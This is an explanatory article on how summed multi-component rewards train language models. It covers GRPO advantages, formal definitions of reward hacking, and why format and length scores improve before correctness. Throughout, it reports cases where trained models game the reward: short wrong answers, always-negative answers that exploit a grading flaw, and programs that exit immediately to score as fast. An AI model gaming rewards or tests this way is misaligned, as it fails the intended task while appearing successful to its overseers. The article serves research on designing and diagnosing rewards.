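# Summed rewards in reinforcement learning: which components a policy optimizes first, and what that reveals about exploitation

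## What is a composite reward, and what counts as exploiting one?

A composite reward combines several scores, called components, into a single number, usually a weighted sum, that developers use to train a language model by reinforcement learning. One component may measure whether an answer is correct, and others whether it follows a template, how long it is, or whether it is safe. The training algorithm receives only the total, so a model can earn a higher reward by improving on easy components while getting worse on the one its developers care about most. Sometimes the developers wanted this trade-off. In other cases it is reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on an imperfect measure of success while doing badly at the intended task.

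Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. For a language model, the *policy* is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A *response* is all the text the model produces, including any reasoning before the final answer. The *reward* is the number that a scoring program or a second model assigns to the response. A *training step* is one update of the model's parameters, which makes high-scoring responses somewhat more probable and low-scoring ones somewhat less. The company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

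### The weighted sum

With K components, the composite reward of a response is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each r is the response's score on one component, often between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight that the designer gives it. The primary component is the one the designer cares about most, commonly correctness. Auxiliary components shape how the model does the task.

Correctness is often the simplest score to state. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming, it checked the model's code against test cases. A right answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

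A format score checks whether a response has the layout that lets a program find the answer and a reader follow the reasoning. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives a score of 1 to a response with a labelled reasoning section of at least 100 characters and an answer after a fixed marker, and 0 otherwise. The minimum length prevents a model from earning the point with almost no text. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which studies models that reason about video, gives partial credit, with 0.5 for the basic layout and 1 for a complete reasoning chain.

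The video models get the full length score up to 1,596 tokens (words or fragments of words), then the score falls linearly towards the hard limit of 4,096. Other designs reward closeness to a target length. In *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), the length score peaks at a set number of tokens and is zero beyond twice that number.

Safety is harder to reduce to a rule. DeepSeek trained a second model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used its output as the safety score. A model can stay safe by refusing everything, so *AUDITPLAN* (2026) adds a usefulness score that penalizes unnecessary refusals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends making safety a hard constraint wherever possible, since a soft penalty in the summed reward may be too weak.

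*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes in full the reward used to train a Cantonese reasoning model. Half of the sum is the task score, such as an exact check of a numerical answer. The other half is the average of three auxiliary scores, for signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the answer and the length of the reasoning. The developers multiply this sum by a format check worth 0 or 1 and by a factor between 0 and 1 for writing in the right language and script. They deliberately kept language out of the sum because, as a fourth auxiliary score, it would have been worth one eighth of the total, against one half for a correct answer, and the policy "would be free to trade the language for the answer".

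Rewards can have many more components than this. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes document pages and was trained on a reward with thirty-four components. Twelve are penalties, each of which stays at zero unless the output contains a particular error.

### From the total to an update

DeepSeek and the developers of the Cantonese and document-reading models all turn totals into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in effect grades on a curve. The current policy first writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the scoring rules give each response its total. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread. The quotient is the response's advantage:

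A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Advantages further from zero cause larger changes, within limits that keep a single step from changing the policy too far.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a math question, and the reward is the sum of scores for correctness, format and length, each with a weight of 1. The four total rewards have a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.09.

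| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, tagged, short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.25 | +1.15 |
| B: right, untagged, short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| C: wrong, tagged, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| D: wrong, untagged, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 | −1.61 |

Response C is wrong, but training makes it more probable. Its reward is above the mean only because D's reward is so low. If the policy had written a second copy of A in place of D, the mean would be 2.5 and the advantage of C would be −1. Every token in C also receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the mistaken arithmetic or the correct tags.

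When all totals in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Mistral therefore dropped such groups when training the model described in *Magistral* (2025). It also subtracted the mean within each group but divided by the standard deviation over a larger batch of responses. The choice of divisor can change how much each component counts.

### Reward profiles

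Responses B and C have the same advantage but different reward profiles, the lists of component scores before addition. The right answer without its tags has the profile (1, 0, 1), and the wrong answer with them has (0, 1, 1). *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this merging of different profiles into one total *profile aliasing*. The Cantonese recipe also allows profile aliasing. Among responses that pass the format and language checks, a right answer with zero on all three auxiliary scores earns 0.5, the same as a wrong answer with full marks on all three.

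*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) gives an example from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model works through the problem in 205 tokens and reaches the right answer, 4. After training on correctness plus a point for staying under 200 tokens, it writes eight tokens and gives the wrong answer, 1. Under the summed reward, both responses score one point.

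Unequal weights can break such ties. Mistral gave 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for format and 0.1 for consistent language, and deducted at most 0.1 for excessive length. Among responses that pass the format check, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. But a right answer outside the required template earns nothing, which is less than the 0.1 a wrong answer earns inside it. Mistral chose that order deliberately, because the checking program takes the answer from a fixed place in the template. So a total that ranks a wrong answer above a right one does not prove that the design is mistaken.

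Information can also be lost before the component scores are added. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The component scores are then themselves misleading, so keeping them separate would not help.

### When a higher total counts as exploitation

To call something exploitation, one needs a standard outside the training reward. That standard is the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants, which the composite reward only approximates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built their definition on a comparison of two policies. A training reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some policy π′ beats another policy π on the training reward and loses to it on the true reward. With J for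 the reward that a policy earns on average, the condition is

J_train(π) < J_train(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values cleaning these rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, but the robot's reward is 1 for each. The robot therefore gets 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen. But the owner prefers a clean kitchen, worth 3, to the other two rooms, worth 2.5. The reward includes the right rooms but gives them the wrong weights. If the true values were 1, 1.5 and 2, equal weights would do no harm, because they would never reverse the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

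Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if a policy change could raise the training reward while lowering the true one. They did not assume that training finds the best policy for the reward it optimizes, because in practice it often settles on something worse and sometimes jumps to new behaviour without warning. The resulting definition is very strict. They proved that if policies may choose among actions at random, a pair is unhackable only when one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. Practically every composite reward is hackable by that standard, so one can infer little from the label alone about whether a particular training run went wrong.

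*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly, as optimization on the training reward that leaves the policy with lower true reward than a base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

The two definitions can disagree about the same run. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length, and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. If accuracy is the true reward, Qwen3-4B-Instruct hacked its reward under both definitions, because the average of the three reward scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4 out of 100 while accuracy fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved on both measures, from 32.3 to 70.5 on the average and from 8.5% to 15.9% in accuracy, so it did not hack its reward relative to the base model. But another run of that model, with reward weights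 that changed during training, reached 16.4% accuracy with an average of only 42.5. The equal-weight policy has a higher summed reward than this one but lower accuracy, which is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues describe. The half-point gap in accuracy may be chance, but one such pair of policies is enough to meet their definition.

### Trade-offs, bad sums and bad components

Even a drop in accuracy below the base model isn't necessarily a fault, because the designer may want more than accuracy. DeepSeek added a score for the share of words in the target language, to stop R1 from mixing languages in its reasoning. Tests showed that this slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept the score because people prefer reasoning they can read. In an intended trade-off like this, the designer accepts a loss on one component to gain something they value more.

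A simplified model from Li and colleagues shows where an intended trade-off ends and reward hacking begins. Assume that a response can be brief or fully worked out, but not both, and that a worked-out response is correct with probability ρ. An unweighted sum of correctness and brevity then favours the brief response, because it always earns its point. Suppose, however, that the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. If ρ is 0.9, a worked-out response is worth 0.81 on average, compared with 0.1 for a brief one, so a policy that always answers briefly is hacking the reward. On problems so hard that ρ is only 0.05, a worked-out response is worth 0.045 on average, so the brief response is better by the designer's own values.

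At ρ = 0.9 both components are valid, but the wrong behaviour earns the higher sum. Li and colleagues therefore define multi-reward hacking as a property of the sum, whatever the quality of the separate scores. Yuan and colleagues report a similar effect, which they call aggregation-induced reward hacking, in a model trained on mathematics. Between steps 35 and 40 its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while its correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as short, well-formatted wrong answers became more common. In the brevity model the wrong behaviour earns the highest total available, whereas in the mathematics run a response with full marks on every component would have earned 3 and the policy was earning about 2. The problem in the mathematics run may lie less in the sum than in the course that training took.

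Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a related fault they call misweighting, in which the training reward contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. They distinguished it from rewards that measure the wrong thing, or only part of the right thing. In one of their simulations, the reward used the average speed of traffic as a stand-in for commuting time. The larger models they trained stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the highway had to brake, which raised both the average speed and the average commuting time. Pan and colleagues counted a fall in true reward for one of four misweighted rewards, compared with four of the five that changed what the reward measured. This count may understate the harm from bad weights, since the true reward also fell in an Atari game with an underweighted smoothness term once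 training ran long enough.

A flawed component rewards something that is bad even by the component's own standard. Rangapur and colleagues tested every component for such flaws on constructed answers before training. Returning a fixed middle score when a component had nothing to compare gave an empty answer a quarter of the summed score. A reading-order check can also reward an empty answer unless it requires content, because an empty sequence is trivially in order. The team's formatting tests counted only the marks that a transcription missed, so without a separate penalty for excess, styling every line would have raised the score. Other developers block known tricks in advance. The format check for the Cantonese model, for example, rejects reasoning sections that contain only "none" or "no reasoning". *Jais 3* (2026) takes a broader approach for an Arabic-centred model, starting from the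 share of instructions that a response satisfies and subtracting penalties for repetition, unsuitable length and the wrong script.

It can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in one component of a reward or in how the components are combined. In programming experiments by Li and colleagues, models earned a reward for speed by writing programs that exit immediately and solve nothing. The score measures running time accurately, but it is wrong as a measure of efficiency, because an efficient program must also do its job. A developer who meant to measure running time will try to change how the scores combine, while one who meant to measure efficiency will rewrite the speed score.

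## Why does the easiest component usually improve first?

Early in training, a format score often climbs while correctness hardly changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning for language models, attributes this to the weighted sum, which rewards format whether or not the answer is right. This shows how format can improve on its own, but explaining why it tends to improve first, and how large its lead should be, requires a rule for how fast each component improves.

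### The covariance rule

Suppose that training multiplies the probability of every response by exp(bR), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here R is the composite reward, and b starts at zero and grows during training. By b = 1, the ratio of the probability of a response with a total reward of 2 to that of a response with a total reward of 1 has grown by a factor of about 2.7. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives this exponential tilt for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of strategies. The derivation assumes training by natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters.

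As b grows, the probability π of a response changes at the rate π(R − mean R). Multiplying this by the response's score on component i, and adding up over all responses, gives the rate at which the mean of that component changes:

d(mean rᵢ)/db = Cov(rᵢ, R) = w₁Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + … + wₖCov(rᵢ, rₖ)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if responses that score high on one quantity also tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it. A score's covariance with itself is its variance. A component rises when the responses that do well on it tend to have high totals, whichever components make those totals high. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves a version of this for changes of any size. When a policy tilts towards one reward, the mean of another reward changes by that reward's covariance with the factor that multiplies each response's probability.

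The rule is simplest for independent pass/fail components, where responses that pass one check are no more or less likely to pass another. The covariances between different components are then zero, and a component with weight w and pass rate p changes at the rate

w × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass/fail score with pass rate p. It is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero when every response passes or every response fails.

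Suppose the reward is the sum of a format score and a correctness score, each with a weight of 1. If half of all responses pass the format check, format starts at a speed of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 5% of answers are right, correctness starts at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Format therefore starts about five times as fast, even though the two have equal weight.

| b | Format pass rate | Format speed | Correctness pass rate | Correctness speed |
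|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 5% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 13% | 0.110 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 28% | 0.202 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 51% | 0.250 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 74% | 0.192 |

Correctness starts improving faster than format at b ≈ 1.5, when format has reached 81% and correctness 19%. In this example, the early lead of format does not slow correctness, which follows exactly the curve it would follow with no format reward. A chart could still give the impression that the policy finished with format before turning to correctness. The correctness curve starts slowly, rises and levels off, similar in shape to the curve that *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) fitted to the total reward in GRPO runs of three models.

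Correctness would need about 5.3 times the weight of format to improve as fast at the start. Developers often give it more weight than format, but less than that. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a reward for school mathematics that gives 2.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 each for the required tags, a numeric answer and the expected structure, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning section and answer section. If correctness again starts at 5% and the three half-point checks at 50%, correctness initially improves at a rate of 2 × 0.0475 = 0.095, and a single independent check at 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. But checks like these overlap. If each response passes either all three or none, their covariances add up and each pass rate rises at 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, about four times as fast as correctness. Correctness would match that rate if it started at 25%. Splitting format into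 several overlapping checks therefore has much the same effect as raising its weight.

Format and correctness are often linked too, because the grading program can read an answer only if it is in the right place. Suppose again that both weights are 1, and that the 5% of responses that earn the correctness point are all in the well-formatted half. The two components then have a covariance of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the format reward raises the starting speed of correctness from 0.0475 to 0.0725.

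### How a component can fall while the total rises

The link can also be negative. For example, a policy might work through a problem at length half the time, and then get it right with probability 0.6. The rest of the time it writes a bare guess, which is always short and wrong.

| Behaviour | Share of responses | Correctness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the problem | 0.5 | 0.6 on average | 0 | 0.6 |
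| Guesses | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Across these two behaviours, correctness has a variance of 0.09 and brevity a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.15. With equal weights, the rule gives

- correctness: 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06
- brevity: 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10
- total: −0.06 + 0.10 = +0.04

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that under an exponential tilt, the mean reward grows at a rate equal to the reward's variance, which is never negative. The variance of the total reward here is 0.04, so its mean must rise. The mean of an individual component is not guaranteed to rise.

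If brevity has a weight of v and correctness keeps its weight of 1, correctness changes at a rate of 0.09 − 0.15v, so it rises when v is below 0.6 and falls when v is above 0.6. At v = 0.6, a guess, which earns v, earns the same average reward as an attempt. At v = 0.5, correctness gains 0.015 and brevity loses 0.025, even though the brevity point is still easier to earn.

This calculation assumes that the policy controls whether it attempts the problem but not whether the attempt succeeds. If training could also make successful attempts more likely than failed ones, we would have to compute the covariances over individual responses. Correctness would then have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it would rise at a rate of 0.06 instead of falling at that rate. Real training probably lies between these two cases, since rewarding a right answer also strengthens some of the reasoning that led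 to it. The harder it is for the model to learn from its occasional successes, the closer training comes to the first case, in which correctness falls.

### What "easy" can mean

People call a component easy for several reasons, and only some of them affect how fast it improves. A component may be easy because most responses already satisfy it, but its reward then varies little between responses. The variance at a pass rate of 95% is the same as at 5%, so the score starts high and rises slowly. *Segmentation before Answering* (2026) trains a model to mark regions of an image before answering questions about it. Supervised examples had taught the model the tags before reinforcement learning began, so format was the easy component. Its score was high from the first step and stayed flat, while the accuracy score rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

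How fast a component improves at first depends on how much it varies among responses to the same prompt, multiplied by its weight and adjusted for its covariance with the other components. Differences between prompts do not count. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has an average accuracy of 50%, but its correctness score never varies within a group of responses to the same prompt. Small groups also often miss rare successes. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer. The responses in those groups differ only in components such as format and length, so only those components affect the update. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that small language models get every sampled answer wrong on most prompts.

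A component may also be easy because it takes few tokens to produce. Wrapping an answer in tags takes only a few, whereas solving the problem may take hundreds. The rule doesn't include length, and a short behaviour that the policy rarely tries can be slow to learn. Han and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which often failed to format their answers. The reward was 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 1 for a right one. After 300 steps, the average reward was still below 0.1 with no upward trend, and the models still didn't format their answers reliably. The small format reward probably contributed, because with a weight of 0.1, format contributes at most 0.025 even at a pass rate of 50%.

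In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a case in which a policy was slow to adopt an easy behaviour. They accepted any sequence of reasoning and answer blocks, including the shortest option, an answer with no reasoning. Their policies ended up giving the answer alone, but in one run of Qwen-2.5-7B the switch came only around step 600, with a surge in reward and a steep drop in length.

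Easy components may still have an advantage that the simple rule leaves out, because a model can use the same format tags on every prompt but needs a different solution for each problem. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, rewarded models for solving math problems correctly. They found that for much of training, the updates for different problems pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so learning to solve one problem did little to help with the next. A format learned on one prompt should carry over better, though their experiments did not test this.

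Finally, a component may be easy because its score is dense, with partial credit for partial success. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), a study of rewards for machine unlearning, argues that graded rewards converge faster because pass/fail scores often cluster at zero. This can hold only if partial credit separates responses that a pass/fail check would score alike. For a given mean, no score between 0 and 1 has a higher variance than a pass/fail score. Suppose that 1% of programs pass all their tests, which gives a pass/fail variance of about 0.01. If partial credit gives half of the programs 0.2 and the other half 0.6, the variance is 0.04. The policy then has a stronger signal to follow, but that signal may lead it towards better partial solutions instead of complete ones.

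### Reward variance and learning speed

The main research on this question began with whole rewards rather than components. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies training on the scores of a reward model, a second model that stands in for human judgement. The paper proves that learning is slow, however accurate the scores are, if they hardly vary among the responses that a policy is likely to give. If V is the variance of the scores under the initial policy, averaged over prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. Because of how language models produce probabilities, the gradient that drives each update is small when the variance is low, and so are the higher derivatives that could make it grow quickly.

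Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on several reward models that they had scaled to a common range, because doubling a reward quadruples its variance. After one pass through the data, the initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward, for which they used a stronger reward model. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the less accurate ones, and it raised the true reward more slowly than they did. These results support the idea that variance governs speed, but they come from a handful of rewards, each used in a separate run, so they do not test it for components that are added together.

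Later papers gave upper and lower bounds on the effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the square root of the reward variance on that prompt. *MMR1* (2025) proves that one training step improves the expected reward by at least an amount proportional to the variance. But the proof assumes that high variance means a large gradient, which is much of what needs to be proved.

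*ReDit* (2025) added random noise to the reward, citing the finding of Razin and colleagues, and reported steadier gradients. But under the covariance rule, noise that is unrelated to the response cannot by itself push the policy towards right answers. It raises the variance of the total, but on average it has no covariance with correctness or any other component. Adding more real components may not strengthen the signal either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves that averaging several groups of criteria gives a score that varies less than any one group's score, unless the groups are perfectly correlated.

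A more serious objection is that high initial variance can still lead a policy into a long stall, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which Razin co-wrote, showed. In the paper's simplest model, every response has its own adjustable parameter. Ordinary gradient training changes that parameter in proportion to the response's current probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. Under an exponential tilt, the change depends only on the advantage.

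In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the policy gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time, the average reward is −0.08, so their advantages are 1.08 and 0.88. The tilt slightly favours the best response, but ordinary gradient training pushes the mediocre one about 40 times as hard, because 0.5 × 0.88 is 0.44 and 0.01 × 1.08 is 0.0108. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can then concentrate on the mediocre response, and that the resulting delay grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer at the start.

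Language models are not trained with the idealized natural policy gradient updates that the covariance rule assumes. Those updates would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every model parameter, which Razin and colleagues call impractical. For a policy with one parameter per independent component, the ordinary gradient changes each pass rate at a speed of w × [p(1 − p)]², which squares the variance. In the first worked example, format would then start improving about 28 times as fast as correctness, rather than five times as fast under the covariance rule. Neither figure reliably predicts the ratio in a real network, which shares its parameters among all responses, and GRPO also rescales its updates. In both calculations format improves faster at first, and the gap is wider with the ordinary gradient.

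Shang and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow both instructions in a pair. One instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb. Satisfying each instruction earned half a point. The model usually learned both if it initially satisfied them about equally often. When it initially satisfied one much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only that one, though with some of these unequal pairs it learned both quickly.

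### The order of learning in practice

Sanyal and colleagues tested the order directly with three formats, each including the one before. The easiest requires a boxed final answer, the next requires the whole response to be in answer tags, and the hardest also requires a reasoning section. All three had equal weights. Across two models and three training algorithms, the score for the boxed answer rose first and levelled off after 200 to 300 steps. The score for the answer tags climbed steeply only after that. According to the paper's introduction, the policies never learned the hardest format, but according to its results section, that score rose last, so only the order of the two easier formats is clear.

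Part of this order follows from the design. Any response that satisfies a harder format also satisfies the easier ones, so the easiest format cannot have a lower pass rate than the others. The long delay between the formats is more informative. It persisted when Sanyal and colleagues made the hardest format worth four times as much as the easiest. The easiest still came first, and the other two rose together after 150 to 200 steps. They read this as a bias towards simplicity strong enough to override the reward. The covariance rule offers a plainer explanation, since a fourfold weight cannot compensate if the policy produces the hardest format, say, a hundred times less often than the easiest.

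In another test, the three formats were mutually exclusive and earned the same reward, and every run settled on the easiest. Under an exponential tilt, formats with equal rewards keep their initial proportions, so one that starts out a hundred times more common than another stays that way. Ordinary gradient updates widen the gap. In both cases, a large enough initial advantage explains the result without a separate bias toward simplicity.

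Components also improve at different speeds when nobody has arranged them by difficulty. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained a model to identify car models, flower species and other closely related categories in pictures. Their rewards differed in convergence speed, range and level of saturation, and they warn that the format reward can saturate early and dilute the influence of the accuracy reward.

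The most detailed evidence on format comes from a mathematics study, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu et al., 2025), which tested how far a model can improve without anyone checking its answers. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in separate runs on correctness alone, on format alone, and on format plus length. For about the first 15 steps, the format-only model kept up with the correctness-trained model in accuracy. The paper estimates that this early phase brought about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model hardly improved from then on, even after 100 steps.

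Since no run combined correctness and format in one sum, the study cannot show which of the two a composite reward would teach first. What it does show is that they can rise together. On the benchmark MATH500, both kinds of training improved both scores:

| Model | Well-formatted responses | Correct answers | Correct answers as a share of well-formatted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.3% | 61.7% | 71% |
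| Trained on correctness | 95.0% | 74.0% | 78% |
| Trained on format | 96.3% | 70.1% | 73% |

The last column estimates accuracy among well-formatted answers by dividing the second score by the first, assuming that badly formatted answers count as wrong. Format training raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points but hardly changed how often well-formatted answers were right, so most of its benefit probably came from answers that the grader could now read. Correctness training also made more answers readable, without a reward for format, and it made the readable answers more accurate.

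An early rise in the format reward can therefore reflect useful learning. Before training, the model could already find at least one correct answer to 94% of the MATH500 problems in 64 tries, and Xin and colleagues conclude that their rewards mainly brought out abilities it already had. How much format-only training helps depends on the model. Measured by the average score on three mathematics benchmarks, it achieved 91% of the gain from correctness training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 59% for a model based on Llama 3.1, and 44% for a mathematical version of Mistral 7B.

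Length moved more slowly than format in these experiments. Under all three rewards, responses became shorter during the first 30 steps. They then grew again only under the length reward, by 14% on average, while accuracy rose by 10.5%. The design encouraged format to improve before length, because a response could earn a positive length score only if its format was right. Xin and colleagues also tried adding correctness to a score that simply increased with length. Responses soon began to hit the maximum length, and accuracy fell. By step 54, the limit cut off 52.9% of responses, often before the final answer.

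## When does an early lead turn into a lasting collapse?

An early lead by an easy component can be harmless, since correctness often catches up once format has saturated. A collapse is a lasting fall in the primary component while the auxiliary components stay high. It has two main causes. In an objective-level failure, the bad behaviour earns the highest total the policy can reach, so better optimization makes the outcome worse. In a path-level failure, a policy that does well on every component would earn more, but training doesn't reach it, often because short wrong answers have replaced the correct ones the model would need to learn from.

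Only a new reward can fix an objective-level failure, but slower learning or more samples per prompt might be enough to fix a path-level one. To tell them apart, one can compare the collapsed policy's total reward with that of another policy built from the same model. If the other policy earns more, the objective alone can't explain the collapse. If it earns less, the cause remains unclear, because a better policy may exist that nobody has found.

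### When the bad behaviour earns the most

The earlier example of a brief and a worked-out response is a special case of a model by Li and colleagues. In the model, a policy faces a single prompt and chooses among three actions. The reward has two pass/fail components, correctness and brevity. One action earns nothing. The auxiliary action, such as a bare guess, always earns the brevity point. The primary action, such as a worked solution, is meant to earn the correctness point. Two probabilities determine the results. The compatibility η is the chance that a response earns both points, and it is the same for the auxiliary and primary actions. The success rate ρ is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it doesn't earn both points.

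| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both points | η | η |
| Brevity only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Correctness only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

If each component has a weight of 1, the auxiliary action earns 1 + η on average and the primary action earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The auxiliary action is therefore ahead by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

which is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the worked solution is right 91% of the time and earns 1.01. The guess is right 10% of the time and earns 1.10.

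According to the paper's theorem, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1 whenever η and ρ are both below 1, even if the policy is initially more likely to choose the primary action. The result holds for the plain sum and for any other rule that is symmetric in the two components, gives a higher reward for one point than for none, and never gives a lower reward for two points than for one.

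The proof pairs outcomes of the two actions and holds the other responses in the group fixed. In a share η of pairs, both actions earn both points. In the rest, the auxiliary action always earns one point, while the primary action earns one point with probability ρ and otherwise nothing. The auxiliary action therefore never has the lower reward within a pair. With the rest of the group fixed, a higher reward never lowers a response's GRPO advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

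A rare action can have a higher advantage than a common one and still become less likely relative to it for a while, because gradient updates favour common actions. But the useless third action gradually disappears. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so once only two actions are left, the one with the higher reward has a positive advantage and the other a negative one.

Li and colleagues simulated this with η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight responses. The policy began with a 45% chance of the primary action and a 5% chance of the auxiliary one. The primary action's probability rose at first, so a developer who stopped watching early would have seen only improvement. That probability later fell, and the auxiliary action's reached 99% after about 10,000 updates. For a designer who values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, a policy that always works the problem out is worth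 0.83 and one that always guesses is worth 0.19.

Much of the theorem follows from comparing average totals. Earlier work had proved that a policy of this kind, trained on the exact gradient, ends up choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Li and colleagues add that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, does not change the winner when the components have equal weight.

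The simplifications also limit how far the theorem applies to language models. Pass/fail scores leave out partial credit, which could narrow or reverse the gap between the actions. The model also gives each action its own parameter, so it ignores the possibility that practice on easy problems might raise the success rate on hard ones. The theorem tracks the average update, but in real training a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may never be sampled, and so never reinforced. Even with averaged updates, the takeover took a million updates in one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5.

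The most restrictive assumption is that η and ρ never change, so the policy can't get better at solving or learn to solve briefly. In the numerical example, a fourth action that is always brief and right 30% of the time would earn 1.3 and beat the other two. Whether a real model has such an option and whether training finds it are empirical questions.

### Brief answers, negative answers and fast programs

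Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response, and tested them on 1,498 other problems. In one setting, a response earned the auxiliary point if it was under 200 tokens. In the other, it earned the point if its final answer was negative, which imitates a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a response can rarely be correct and also earn this point.

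They compared the plain sum with several other rules. The minimum rule gives a reward only when a response satisfies both components. The constrained rule starts with half weight on the auxiliary component, raises the weight while fewer than half of the responses satisfy it, and lowers the weight when more than half do. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is right.

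| Training reward | Pass@4, brevity setting | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4, negative setting | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Constrained | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |

When Li and colleagues added brevity and negative answers to correctness in a single sum, the policies learned brevity first and negative answers second, and fewer than 2% of their answers were right. The smaller model behaved similarly under the plain sum. Its pass@4 was 0.481 for correctness alone, 0.138 with brevity, and 0.026 with negative answers.

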